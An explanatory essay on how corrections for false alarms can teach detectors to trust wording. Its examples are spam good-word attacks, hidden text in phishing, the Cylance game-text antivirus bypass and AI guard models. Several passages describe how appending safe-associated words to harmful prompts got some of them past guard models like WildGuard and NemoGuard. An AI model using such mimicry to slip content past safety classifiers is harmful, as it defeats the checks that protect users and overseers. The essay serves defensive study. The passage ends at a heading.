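# Harmful content in trusted wording: do fixes for false alarms weaken detectors?

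## How a detector learns to trust words

A harmful-content detector is a program that classifies incoming material as harmful or harmless. Email services use detectors to catch spam, antivirus products use them to check files, and AI companies use them to check users' requests and the AI's answers. All detectors make mistakes, and users complain about the false alarms, such as an invoice sent to the spam folder or an ordinary program deleted by antivirus software. Makers respond by teaching the detector to accept certain files, words or phrasings. This could let attackers get harmful content through by putting it in the accepted wording. The concern first arose with email and has returned with guard models, which are separate models that classify an AI system's prompts or responses as harmful or harmless.

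Whether fixes for false alarms weaken a detector, and by how much, depends on how the detector turns words into a verdict. Much of that process is arithmetic.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Nearly all of these detectors are classifiers. A classifier takes a single input, extracts features from it and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). A feature can be any property that a program can measure, such as the presence of a word, a subject line in capitals or the path an email took to arrive. The classifier combines the features into a score and compares the score with a threshold to reach a verdict. The programmer Paul Graham's spam filter, described in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), computed the probability that each message was spam and treated anything above 0.9 as spam.

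Such a detector can flag a harmless input, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, so the right setting depends on which error is worse. Graham judged that for most users, losing a legitimate email is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam. AI companies make the same judgment at a larger scale. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set thresholds at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, by choosing a false positive rate first. They tuned one classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

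Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because harmful inputs are rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a million posts, 100 of which a classifier should find. A classifier that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate but miss all 100. Researchers therefore report recall, the share of harmful inputs that the detector flags, and precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful.

Raising the threshold also lets through a little more of every kind of harm, whereas false alarms tend to come in clusters. *Clio* (2024), an analysis of real conversations with Claude, found clusters of harmless conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, including requests for résumé advice and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Makers would rather fix a cluster like these than loosen the entire safety system, and they usually do so by changing how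 much particular words count.

### What a word weighs

Suppose a detector puts the probability that a message is harmful at *p*. The odds of harm are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the natural logarithm of the odds is a convenient score: zero means even odds, positive numbers lean toward harmful and negative numbers toward harmless. On this scale a word has a weight, which is the logarithm of how common it is in harmful messages divided by how common it is in harmless ones. If words occur independently of one another within each class, the weights simply add:

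$$\text{log-odds of harm} = \ln\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{harmful})}{P(w_i \mid \text{harmless})}$$

The term before the sum is the starting point, which reflects how common harm is before anyone looks at the words. The statistician I. J. Good traced the method to Alan Turing's work around 1940. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, Good calls the logarithm the "weight of evidence" and credits Turing with the theorem that weights add when the pieces of evidence are independent under both hypotheses. Text classifiers that assume this independence are called naive Bayes classifiers.

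In an invented example, the content of a message brings its log-odds of harm to +4, a probability of about 98%. A word that appears in 2% of harmful messages and 20% of harmless ones has a weight of ln(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3. Adding that word to the message lowers the total to +1.7, a probability of about 85%. Adding a second word with the same statistics lowers it to about −0.6, or 35%, even though all the harmful content is still there. Getting the message past the detector takes both words at a threshold of even odds, but only one at Graham's threshold of 0.9, which is +2.2 in log-odds.

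Saying that a detector trusts a word means only that the word has a negative weight. These words are trusted cues, and the inputs that score as harmless because of them, whatever else they contain, form a safe-looking region.

The subtraction itself is reasonable. Graham counted it as a merit because the ordinary words in an innocent email can offset a single lurid one. Without it, false alarms go up. The weak spot in the example is the 2%, which comes from harmful messages collected in the past, whose writers had no particular reason to use the word. A writer who has learned that the word helps can use it as often as they like. Good also lists a theorem that new evidence points, on average, toward the true hypothesis, but that average assumes the evidence arises with the stated probabilities, and an attacker who picks the words changes those probabilities.

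The independence assumption makes this problem worse. Suppose the two trusted words always occur together, in both classes. The second word then adds no information, so the correct total is +1.7, which is still on the harmful side. Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice and gets −0.6. Words typical of professional writing do tend to occur together, so a classifier that only adds up word scores will treat familiar wording as stronger evidence of harmlessness than it is. Most guard models are neural networks, which don't make this assumption. A network can learn that two words are redundant, or that a reassuring phrase means nothing next to a dangerous request, but whether it does depends on its training examples.

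Rare words need separate handling. If a word never appears in the harmful training examples, its weight is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, so it overrides any amount of evidence of harm. Jurafsky and Martin describe the standard remedy, which is to add one to every count. Graham instead kept each word's spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99. Even so, a word at the 0.01 limit weighs about −4.6, enough to cancel the +4 in the example by itself.

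### Three kinds of correction

The same arithmetic applies when a developer fixes a false alarm. To continue the invented example, suppose a phrase appears in 2% of harmful and 2% of harmless training messages, so its weight is zero. The detector still flags legitimate messages that contain it, because of other words that often appear near it. The developer gathers more harmless messages with the phrase, labels them harmless and retrains the detector. If the harmless set held 10,000 messages, 200 of them with the phrase, adding 2,250 more raises the phrase's share to 20%. The phrase is now ten times as common in the benign class (the inputs that the detector should let through) as in the harmful class, and its weight is −2.3. False alarms become less frequent, but the phrase also lowers the score of every harmful message that contains it by the same amount. If the developer also adds the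 phrase to harmful examples until it reaches 20% there, the weight returns to zero.

| Training data | Harmful messages with the phrase | Harmless messages with the phrase | Weight of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Harmless examples added | 2% | 20% | −2.3 |
| Harmful examples added as well | 20% | 20% | 0 |

With its weight back at zero, the phrase no longer makes a text look harmless, so the classifier has to separate the classes by some other difference, preferably intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) is a real example of the bottom row. It describes a guard model trained on harmful and harmless examples that share the same sensitive vocabulary.

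Adding harmless examples is probably the most common way to correct false alarms in detectors that learn from data. Graham used a crude version of this when he doubled the counts of all words from legitimate mail, which moves an ordinary word's weight toward harmless by ln 2, about 0.7. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the predecessor of the Anthropic system above, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They started from a written list of restricted topics and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry, and used a language model to generate training examples for both. They call the permitted categories essential for limiting refusals of legitimate requests.

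An allowlist is simpler. It lists the items, or features of items, that the detector accepts as harmless. In log-odds terms, each entry has a weight of minus infinity, so nothing else in the input can outweigh it. A list of exact files, each identified by a cryptographic fingerprint, is hard to abuse, because a harmful file has a different fingerprint. A list of words is easier to abuse, because a listed word gets any message past the filter. Graham's earlier software let the user make such a list, and Graham then noticed that the statistical filter had the same effect without one. A word common in one person's mail and absent from that person's spam became "effectively a kind of password for sending mail to me".

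A written exception is a sentence in a policy stating that some content is acceptable although it resembles harm. For a long time, such sentences guided only the people who labeled the training data. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that a traditional classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from the labeled examples. The model it announces takes both the policy and the content as input, so a developer can add an exception by editing the policy, without retraining. Such an exception can express conditions that word counts can't, for instance that a violent expression is acceptable when it is incidental to the text. One moderation guideline in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) has a similar clause. The effect of such a clause is hard to predict because it depends on how the model interprets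 "incidental" in each case, and the same study found errors in both directions that came from models failing to follow the criterion they were given.

### Trust without a correction

Detectors also learn to trust words that nobody meant them to trust. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the world. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that recognizes cows well on grass but fails when they are elsewhere. In the training pictures, grass predicted the label "cow" almost as well as the animal did. Ordinary testing does not reveal the problem, because the test pictures usually come from the same source and also show cows on grass. A bigger dataset with the same pattern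 does not help much either.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) explain in *Competency Problems* why more data fails to help. They start from an ideal dataset in which no single word helps predict the label, and they suppose that the collector discards, with probability *r*, each example that pairs a given word with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining examples, the probability of the favored label given the word is 1/(2 − *r*). This probability doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way only makes the bias easier to detect. With *r* = 0.9, the odds of the favored label are ten to one, the same ratio as in the invented correction above. Gathering only harmless examples of a phrase therefore has about the same effect on that phrase as discarding nine in ten of the harmful examples that contain it.

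The false alarms that prompt a correction often come from a shortcut, in which the detector treats certain words as signs of harm. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a study of AI agents trained to resist attacks, traces over-refusal to words that are frequent in the attack samples and underrepresented in the harmless ones. A careless correction teaches the detector the opposite shortcut, which is to treat certain words as signs that a text is harmless.

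*Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) examined WildGuard, an open guard model trained on partly synthetic data in which safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful prompts tend to be commands. The words most strongly tied to the safe label made up 33.0% of the average safe training prompt and 9.6% of the average harmful one. The researchers then appended up to a hundred such words to each of 683 harmful prompts without changing the requests. WildGuard wrongly accepted 20 of these prompts, and another guard model, NemoGuard, wrongly accepted 135. Judging by their recall on the same benchmark, the two models would have accepted about 5 and 40 without the added words.

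These detectors do trust certain words, and they learned to do so in ordinary training, not through a fix for false alarms. The effect is much weaker than the log-odds sum would suggest. A hundred trusted words would get almost any message past a classifier that only adds up word scores, yet NemoGuard still flagged about four-fifths of the prompts. These models respond to more than vocabulary, at least for requests as blunt as these.

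The words that led WildGuard to miss some harmful prompts also prevented false alarms, so removing its trust in them lowered its precision. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt to destroy its meaning, ran WildGuard on the result and subtracted part of that score from the original one. At full strength, with the correction aimed at safe-associated words, average recall over six benchmarks rose from 93.6% to 95.0%, while precision fell from 69.2% to 65.1%.

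Probes, small classifiers that work on a language model's internal activations, look more fragile. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the researchers removed telltale words from the test prompts. AUROC is the chance that a harmful input gets a higher score than a harmless one, so random guessing would give 0.5. A value below 0.10 means that the probes ranked the prompts almost exactly backwards, so the remaining cues must have led them to score harmless prompts higher than harmful ones.

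### When a trusted cue can be exploited

Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious in tasks that require understanding language. Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that nearly every feature correlates with the label in all but very rare circumstances, so someone who knows the domain has to judge which correlations threaten robustness. Balancing the data word by word doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a model that can exploit single words can also exploit some combinations of them, as *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues. A phrase that has no weight on its own may still affect a detector's prediction when it appears with other words.

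An attacker can exploit a cue that a detector trusts if the cue is easy to add, it offsets evidence of harm, and nobody verifies it.

Some harmless cues, such as a paragraph of bland prose, are easy to add without spoiling the harmful part. Graham guessed that spammers would find email headers, which record a message's route, harder to disguise than the text. Summing log-odds lets harmless cues offset harmful ones, but this is a design choice, and some malware detectors don't let harmless features lower the score at all. Verification matters most for cues that make a claim, because anyone can type that they are a professional with a legitimate need. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes systems that can refuse restricted content and tell the user which verification would unlock it, though it concedes that some verifications may be too difficult to obtain.

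If any of these conditions fails, mimicry (giving harmful content the features of the benign class while keeping it harmful) becomes difficult or pointless, however heavily the detector relies on the cue. The conditions apply equally to spam filters, antivirus products and guard models, and the cases that follow depend on them.

In each case, we also need to know how the detector came to trust the wording. If ordinary training produced that trust, as in WildGuard, the detector would still miss harmful content in that wording even if its maker stopped correcting false alarms. To attribute the trust to a correction, one would want to compare the same detector's results on the same harmful inputs before and after the change.

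## Spam filters and the words of legitimate email

Email was an early test of whether attackers can exploit the words a detector associates with harmless content. By 2004, spammers were padding their messages with ordinary vocabulary. In what researchers came to call a good word attack, the sender leaves the advertisement unchanged and adds words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. This is a clear example of additive evasion, a form of mimicry that adds harmless features without removing harmful ones.

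### Guessing the words, or testing them on the filter

The most detailed early measurements come from Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters and then attacked both, using messages that volunteers on Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had received and labeled as spam or legitimate. The training set held 500,000 messages from before May 2004, and the test set held 10,000 sent to different users in the first week of that May. The filters used just under 290,000 features, which were the words in the subject and body plus some properties of the headers.

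One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, also called logistic regression. Both filters add up weights, but naive Bayes computes each weight separately, while maximum entropy training adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam at the same false positive rate.

To compare the naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters, Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 would then get half of the blocked spam through. The maximum entropy filter, the more accurate of the two, put far more weight on a few features. On this scale, the feature most indicative of legitimate email had a weight of −0.63 in that filter, compared with −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter.

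An attacker who gets no feedback from the filter has to guess which words it associates with legitimate email. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam on average, because so many spammers had already tried this that the filters had learned to count such words as a bad sign. The most common English words lowered the spam score, but the attacker needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. It worked better to choose words that were much more frequent in public collections of ordinary text, such as news articles, than in an archive of spam. With the best collection for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. The choice of collection mattered, since the news articles that gave the 112-word result required 735 words against the maximum entropy filter.

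An attacker with an account on the service can do better by sending test messages and checking which ones arrive. The table shows how many added words let half of the blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words, best collection | 898 | 845 |
| Words common in ordinary text and rare in spam, best collection | 112 | 149 |
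| Feedback from about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Feedback from about 62,000 to 69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Nine words were enough to get spam past the more accurate filter, because testing finds the few features with very large weights. Lowd and Meek also trained a maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attacks on it needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. The researchers expected an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy.

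Nobody had corrected these filters for false alarms. They counted the words of legitimate mail as signs of legitimacy because they had been trained on such mail, and the attack would have worked just as well if no Hotmail user had ever complained about a lost message. The researchers had set the false positive rate at 10%, a high figure that they attributed partly to users' labeling mistakes. When they briefly tried 5%, both filters became more vulnerable to added words. They give no figures, but the result makes sense, since a filter that flags less mail has a higher threshold, and a typical spam message exceeds it by a smaller margin. Reducing false alarms did weaken the filters in this case, but through the higher threshold and not because particular words gained new weight as signs of legitimate mail.

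### The dispute over "Bayesian poisoning"

Filter makers disagreed about whether padding spam with extra words worked in practice, and both sides had products to sell. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviewed the evidence for the trade journal Virus Bulletin. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filter, said that added words defeated Bayesian filters. Process Software and Paul Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, said that the words had little effect. Graham-Cumming also had a stake, as the representative of POPFile, another Bayesian filter. In a 2004 experiment, Graham-Cumming added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got past POPFile.

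Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, found that adding words to spam could get it past one filter but not another. In 2004 they added between 10 and 400 words to one short spam, made 1,000 versions at each length and ran them through two filters. CRM114 caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also rate a message as "unsure", rated 943 of the 1,000 versions with 100 common English words added as legitimate and the rest as unsure. When the added words were chosen at random from a dictionary, it rated none of the versions with 100 added words as legitimate, but 858 of those with 400.

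These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 900 or so common words that Lowd and Meek needed against naive Bayes. Much of the gap is probably due to the test message, which had only a subject line, one sentence and a link, so the added words had little evidence of spam to outweigh. Graham-Cumming notes that critics also objected to the messages' minimal headers, since most Bayesian filters use headers heavily. On the SpamBayes developers' mailing list, Meyer (2006) summed up the experience by saying that random words were "pretty ineffective" and that random paragraphs, such as news clippings, did a bit better.

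All of this follows from the log-odds weights. An added word helps the spammer only if the filter has given it a negative weight. A common English word appears about as often in spam as in legitimate mail, so its weight is close to zero and it takes hundreds of such words to move the score. A random dictionary word may be missing from the filter's training data, or may have appeared there mainly in earlier padded spam. Spammers gain most from words that appear disproportionately in the legitimate mail of the filter's users.

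Graham argued in 2002 that spammers could never find the words that mark a person's mail as legitimate, because they are the names of friends and terms from work, which differ for every recipient. This is a good argument when a filter is trained on one person's mail, but Lowd and Meek's filters served a whole webmail service. They therefore relied on the vocabulary of legitimate mail in general, which anyone can approximate from public text. Spammers also have more reason to test a shared filter. Lowd and Meek think 100,000 test messages would be reasonable for a word list that gets ten million emails through, whereas even 10,000 might be too many against a filter that guards 1,000 accounts.

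Graham-Cumming's own test with feedback required sending 10,000 messages to a single user, and it relied on a remote image to detect when a message had been opened. Blocking remote images was enough to stop it. The review concludes that poisoning is real "but either impractical or defeatable". That seems fair for personal filters in 2006, but it is less reassuring for a large service, where an attacker can get feedback by opening an account.

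### What retraining costs

The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. They split their test messages into two sets of 5,000 and padded the spam in the first set with words from a list of 1,000 that they had found by testing the filter. They added words to each spam message until it got through or they had added 100. Then they put the padded spam in the training data, with extra copies to give it more influence, and tested the retrained filters on the second set.

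Before retraining, the padding made naive Bayes block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on how the attacker had built the list, and made the maximum entropy filter block over 99% less. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack, whether or not it was padded. Retraining had put the trusted words into the harmful examples too, so the words no longer counted as evidence that a message was harmless.

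Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) point out in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam* that the remedy works only if new spam contains the same added words as the spam in the training data. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they assume, and hope, that a filter's maker can retrain it faster than spammers can find new lists of words to add.

Retraining can also bring back false alarms, because a word that loses its negative weight no longer protects the legitimate messages that contain it. Lowd and Meek compared filters at a fixed false positive rate, so any such loss would have appeared as missed spam. They found almost no loss. But in a 2004 experiment at Dalhousie University, described by Graham-Cumming, researchers added common English words to the spam they used for training and testing, and the filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and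 from 94% to 84% in another. In the first test, the share of flagged messages that were legitimate roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%.

Graham-Cumming treats this as a separate kind of attack, in which the spammer aims to make the filter count innocent words as signs of spam. Even when the spammer has no such aim, training on padded spam corrects the missed spam but causes false alarms. The obvious fix for the false alarms is to train on more legitimate mail containing the same words, which makes those words useful to spammers again. To avoid this, the Dalhousie researchers suggested ignoring common words or moving the weight toward zero for any word that an attacker could easily guess.

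### Scoring a message in pieces

Retraining changes the weights but still lets harmless words offset harmful ones. Jorgensen and colleagues changed how the filter combines evidence. Their filter splits a message into segments, scores each one separately and classifies the whole message as spam if any segment is spam. They took the idea from multiple-instance learning, a method inspired by problems in chemistry. A drug molecule can fold into several shapes, and it counts as active if any of them binds to the target.

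The scores are probabilities. If segment *j* has probability *p<sub>j</sub>* of being spam, the probability for the message is

$$P(\text{spam}) = 1 - \prod_j (1 - p_j)$$

Suppose the advertisement scores 0.9 and a block of padding scores 0.01. Under the any-segment rule, the message scores 1 − (0.1 × 0.99), or about 0.90. A filter that started from even odds and added the log-odds of the two parts, +2.2 and −4.6, would get −2.4, a probability of about 8%. Padding that stays in its own segment can't lower the any-segment score, however low its own score is.

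Training such a filter takes some extra work because users label whole messages without marking which part of a spam message is objectionable. The training algorithm therefore adjusts the word weights until the combined probabilities fit the message labels.

Splitting the message is the hard part, and the researchers tried four methods. The simplest cut each message in half. Another sorted the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, based on their frequencies in the training mail. The other two were geometric methods that treated a message as a list of numbers, compared it with the average spam and the average legitimate message, and built one segment from each comparison.

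They sorted 36,674 messages from a public collection by date, then trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next. They padded half of the spam with up to 500 words drawn at random from the 1,000 words most typical of the collection's legitimate mail. The table shows each filter's recall at 90% precision.

| Filter | Recall, no words added | Recall, 500 words added to half the spam |
|---|---|---|
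| Any-segment rule, split by word type | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Any-segment rule, split in half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Any-segment rule, split by projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Any-segment rule, split by subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Only half of the spam had padding, so a recall of 50% is roughly what we would expect if naive Bayes had missed every padded message. Surprisingly few of the added words could have contributed to this, because the filters used only 500 features and about nine in ten of the added words were not among them.

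Splitting messages by word type almost removed the effect of padding, because the added words ended up in the legitimate-looking segment and left the spam-like one unchanged. On ordinary mail, though, this filter missed 3.7% of the spam, compared with 1.4% for logistic regression. The researchers also tried keeping only the spam-like words. This made the filter immune to padding, but its recall never rose above 75.7%. Words that aren't suspicious also carry information, so a filter that ignores them misses more spam even when no one is attacking it.

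The other ways of splitting a message failed. Cutting it in half works as long as the padding is all in one half, but a long enough block of padding spills into the other. When the researchers scattered the trusted words throughout the message, recall fell further, to 50.6%. Splitting by projection or subtraction doesn't depend on where the words are, but it did little better than an ordinary filter. The any-segment rule therefore protects a filter only to the extent that the split separates harmful content from harmless content.

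They also tested a worst case, in which the attacker knows the training data and the filter's features and adds every trusted word to every spam. Recall fell below 6% for all three ordinary filters. Splitting by word type still caught 74.3% of the spam, but its precision dropped to 77.2%, and the researchers considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes. Real spammers don't know that much about a filter, though, and the any-segment rule was promising enough that malware researchers later applied it to software.

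### Harmless text in current email

Visible padding may puzzle the recipient. Senders can avoid this by using email formatting to hide the text from the reader while leaving it in the source that a filter processes. Security companies call this text salting. *Too salty to handle*, a 2025 report by Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, describes more than a year of monitoring the technique. In a month of messages that Cisco's customers had reclassified, hidden content was much more common in spam and other malicious mail than in legitimate mail.

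The best estimate of how often phishing emails contain meaningful hidden text comes from a small sample. In *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined 386 phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) that French users reported during 2024. They found meaningful hidden text in 59 of them (15.3%), including news articles, Wikipedia passages and ordinary order confirmations. Sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 19%. Senders also hid long random strings, which don't imitate legitimate mail, in 58 emails, often alongside meaningful hidden text.

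Newer reports suggest that the practice has continued on a large scale. In *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026), Barracuda counts more than a million attacks since April 2026 in a single campaign of fake retail rewards, whose emails contained hidden stories, small talk and project notes. Barracuda sells email security, so it has an interest in the threat, but academic researchers also describe the practice as common. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content*, analyzed 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 and write that such emails "routinely embed invisible text to evade detection". They removed this text before their analysis and don't say what share of the emails contained it.

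There is much less evidence that hidden text works. Barracuda detected all of the million messages in its count. Dalmiere and colleagues ran their sample through SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, and found no significant link between hidden meaningful text and the spam score. If anything, the emails with hidden text scored slightly higher. They tested only one filter in one configuration, and their analysis couldn't show what the same emails would have scored without the text. Cisco Talos calls the effect on email defenses underexplored, but gives examples with a small language model. In one, hidden text changed the intent the model assigned to a phishing email from requesting action to scheduling a meeting. Barracuda says this weakness arises because language models often receive an email's source code with no indication of which parts the recipient can see.

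Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before any other component analyzes the message. A filter that does this doesn't need to decide whether the hidden words are trustworthy. Treating all hidden content as a sign of spam would be riskier, since legitimate senders also hide tracking images and alternative layouts for different screens. Barracuda advises comparing the message the user sees with its source, and giving weight to evidence outside the text, such as the sender's reputation and the links.

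This other evidence also helped against a different trick, in a campaign that Microsoft (2026) describes. The senders hid harmful features instead of adding harmless ones, by putting invisible characters inside suspicious words so that a filter searching for those words would miss them. At its peak in February 2026, the campaign reached 2.37 million messages in a day. Microsoft's filters flagged more than 99% of the messages through layers that did not depend on noticing the characters, including checks on senders, links and authentication, and in some cases software that reads the text from a picture of the message.

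The characters are so rare in normal mail that their presence alone also became a good warning sign. Microsoft's first rule for detecting them raised false alarms on messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters, so Microsoft added an exception for those three flags.

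## The antivirus product that trusted a video game

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini showed that CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product for businesses, would accept most known malware as harmless if they added text from a popular online game. They reported this in *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), a post on the website of their Sydney security company, Skylight Cyber. They thought a correction to the detector was to blame, whereas nobody had corrected the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked.

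Cylance's antivirus product relied more heavily on machine learning than competing products did, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). The product also used signatures, which match known malware, and hand-written rules, but Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, told Vice that the AI took precedence.

### How the product scored a program

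The product first measured a program file's properties, such as its structure and the readable text inside it, and turned them into 7,000 numbers. A neural network combined these into a score from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless. This scale ran in the opposite direction to the log-odds scores used earlier.

Many of the 7,000 numbers depended on whether the file contained particular pieces of text. Most properties of a program are hard to change without breaking it, but anyone can add text that the program never uses.

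A second mechanism could overrule the network. Skylight Cyber compares it to a list of exceptions with a few dozen entries, each describing a family of programs to accept or block. Cylance had applied for a patent on such a mechanism in 2017. The patent, *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval* (Luan, Wolff and Wallace, 2019), treats each file as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. A boundary divides the malicious side from the clean side, but some clean files end up on the malicious side. The system looks there for clusters that contain no known malware and defines a region around each one by a center and a radius. It accepts any new file that falls inside such a region. The same method can catch malware on the clean side.

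This is an allowlist whose entries are regions instead of exact files. One entry in CylancePROTECT bore the name of a well-known online game.

### What the researchers inferred and what Cylance confirmed

Ashkenazy and Zini first considered making malware resemble an accepted family closely enough to fall inside its region. They dropped the idea because the comparison used thousands of features, some extremely hard to change. But the exception list gave them a clue. They guessed that the network had raised false alarms on the game, and that Cylance had added an exception as a quick fix and later retrained the network to classify the game correctly. If so, the retraining might have taught the network to treat the game's text as a sign that a file was harmless. They tested this by adding the text to malware, and the scores jumped.

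On this account there were two corrections, and only the second failed. Later summaries tend to merge them. For example, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) describes the attack as copying features used by the exception list into malicious files. The researchers' own post is the better guide, and in it they treat the exception list as too hard to imitate.

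They acknowledge that their explanation of why the network trusted the text is partly speculation. The patent shows that Cylance designed such exceptions for clean files that a model had wrongly flagged, but it doesn't mention the game. Another Cylance patent application, *Artefact Classification Using Xenospace Centroids* (Beveridge, Buckingham and colleagues, 2020), filed in December 2018, makes the idea of a quick remedy more plausible. It explains that retraining a deployed model is expensive and proposes a related add-on that a company can deploy quickly. Ashkenazy was less tentative when speaking to Vice, saying that Cylance "were getting false positives for games".

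The vendor, renamed BlackBerry Cylance after BlackBerry bought it that year, confirmed much less. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) verified that malware could bypass one component of the product. SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* quotes the company as saying that the technique manipulated "a specific type of feature" and led the model to a wrong conclusion "in limited circumstances". The statements quoted in the press mention neither the game nor a correction for false alarms.

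Permeh came closest to conceding the researchers' point in telling Vice that a model trained on good files learns their attributes, and that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that". But the remark could describe ordinary training just as well as a correction.

In a September 2019 update, Skylight Cyber added that text from many other games worked just as well. The update doesn't say whether those games were also on the exception list. If they weren't, a correction for one game wouldn't explain why their text worked too. Cylance may have corrected false alarms on games as a group, or the network's training data may simply have included many harmless games and little malware containing similar text. The correction is a plausible cause, but confirming it would require the network's scores from before and after the suspected retraining, which only Cylance had.

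### How often the added text worked

Scores for individual files rose sharply. Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, went from −852 to +999. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, went from −1000 to +545, according to Vice. The harmful code in both files was unchanged, so this was additive evasion, like the padding in spam.

Ashkenazy and Zini then tested the top ten malware programs of May 2019, as listed by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, and 384 malicious files from online collections. Other figures come from *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks security flaws.

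| Test | Share accepted as harmless | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Ten leading malware programs | 100% | Skylight Cyber |
| 384 malicious files, first test | about 84% | Vice |
| 384 malicious files, stronger version of the test | 88.54% | Skylight Cyber |
| The researchers' result, as summarized in the warning | about 85% | CERT Coordination Center |
| Cylance's internal test | 50% | CERT Coordination Center |

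Most of these numbers are compatible. The "close to 90%" in the researchers' summary is the 88.54% from the stronger test, or 340 of the 384 files. The 85% in the warning is probably the first result, rounded. Ten out of ten isn't surprising either, because with a true success rate of 84%, all ten programs would get through about one time in six.

In the first test, the average score rose from −920 to +630. The lowest possible score is −1000, so an average of −920 means that at most 8% of the files could have scored above zero before the text was added. The added text must therefore account for nearly all of the misses.

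The vendor's 50% is harder to explain. Chance can't account for the gap, because a sample of 384 files has a margin of error of only about five percentage points. Cylance must have tested different malware, added different text or counted success differently, but the warning gives no details. According to the warning, an attacker would need little effort "either way", which seems right, because even at 50%, an attacker with several malicious programs to choose from would soon find one that got through.

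These experiments were also much easier to run than tests on a webmail filter, where each attempt means sending a message. Ashkenazy and Zini had a copy of the product on their own computers and could score as many files as they liked without Cylance noticing. Raff and colleagues attribute the attack's success to this kind of access, which antivirus companies give to anyone who buys their software. They call the attack a rediscovery of the good word attack on spam filters and group it with attacks that outside researchers have demonstrated but criminals may never have used.

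### The dispute over "universal"

Ashkenazy and Zini called their method a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance replied that it was "not a universal bypass as reported" but a way around one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances".

Taken literally, "universal" was too strong, since 44 of the 384 files failed to get through in the researchers' best test. But they used the word to mean a simple treatment that works on almost any malicious program without tailoring, and their results support that claim. The vendor's point about a single component is weaker, because the researchers also ran modified malware on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, and nothing else in the product stopped it. The classification from the component they had fooled took precedence.

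### Did the fix remove the trust?

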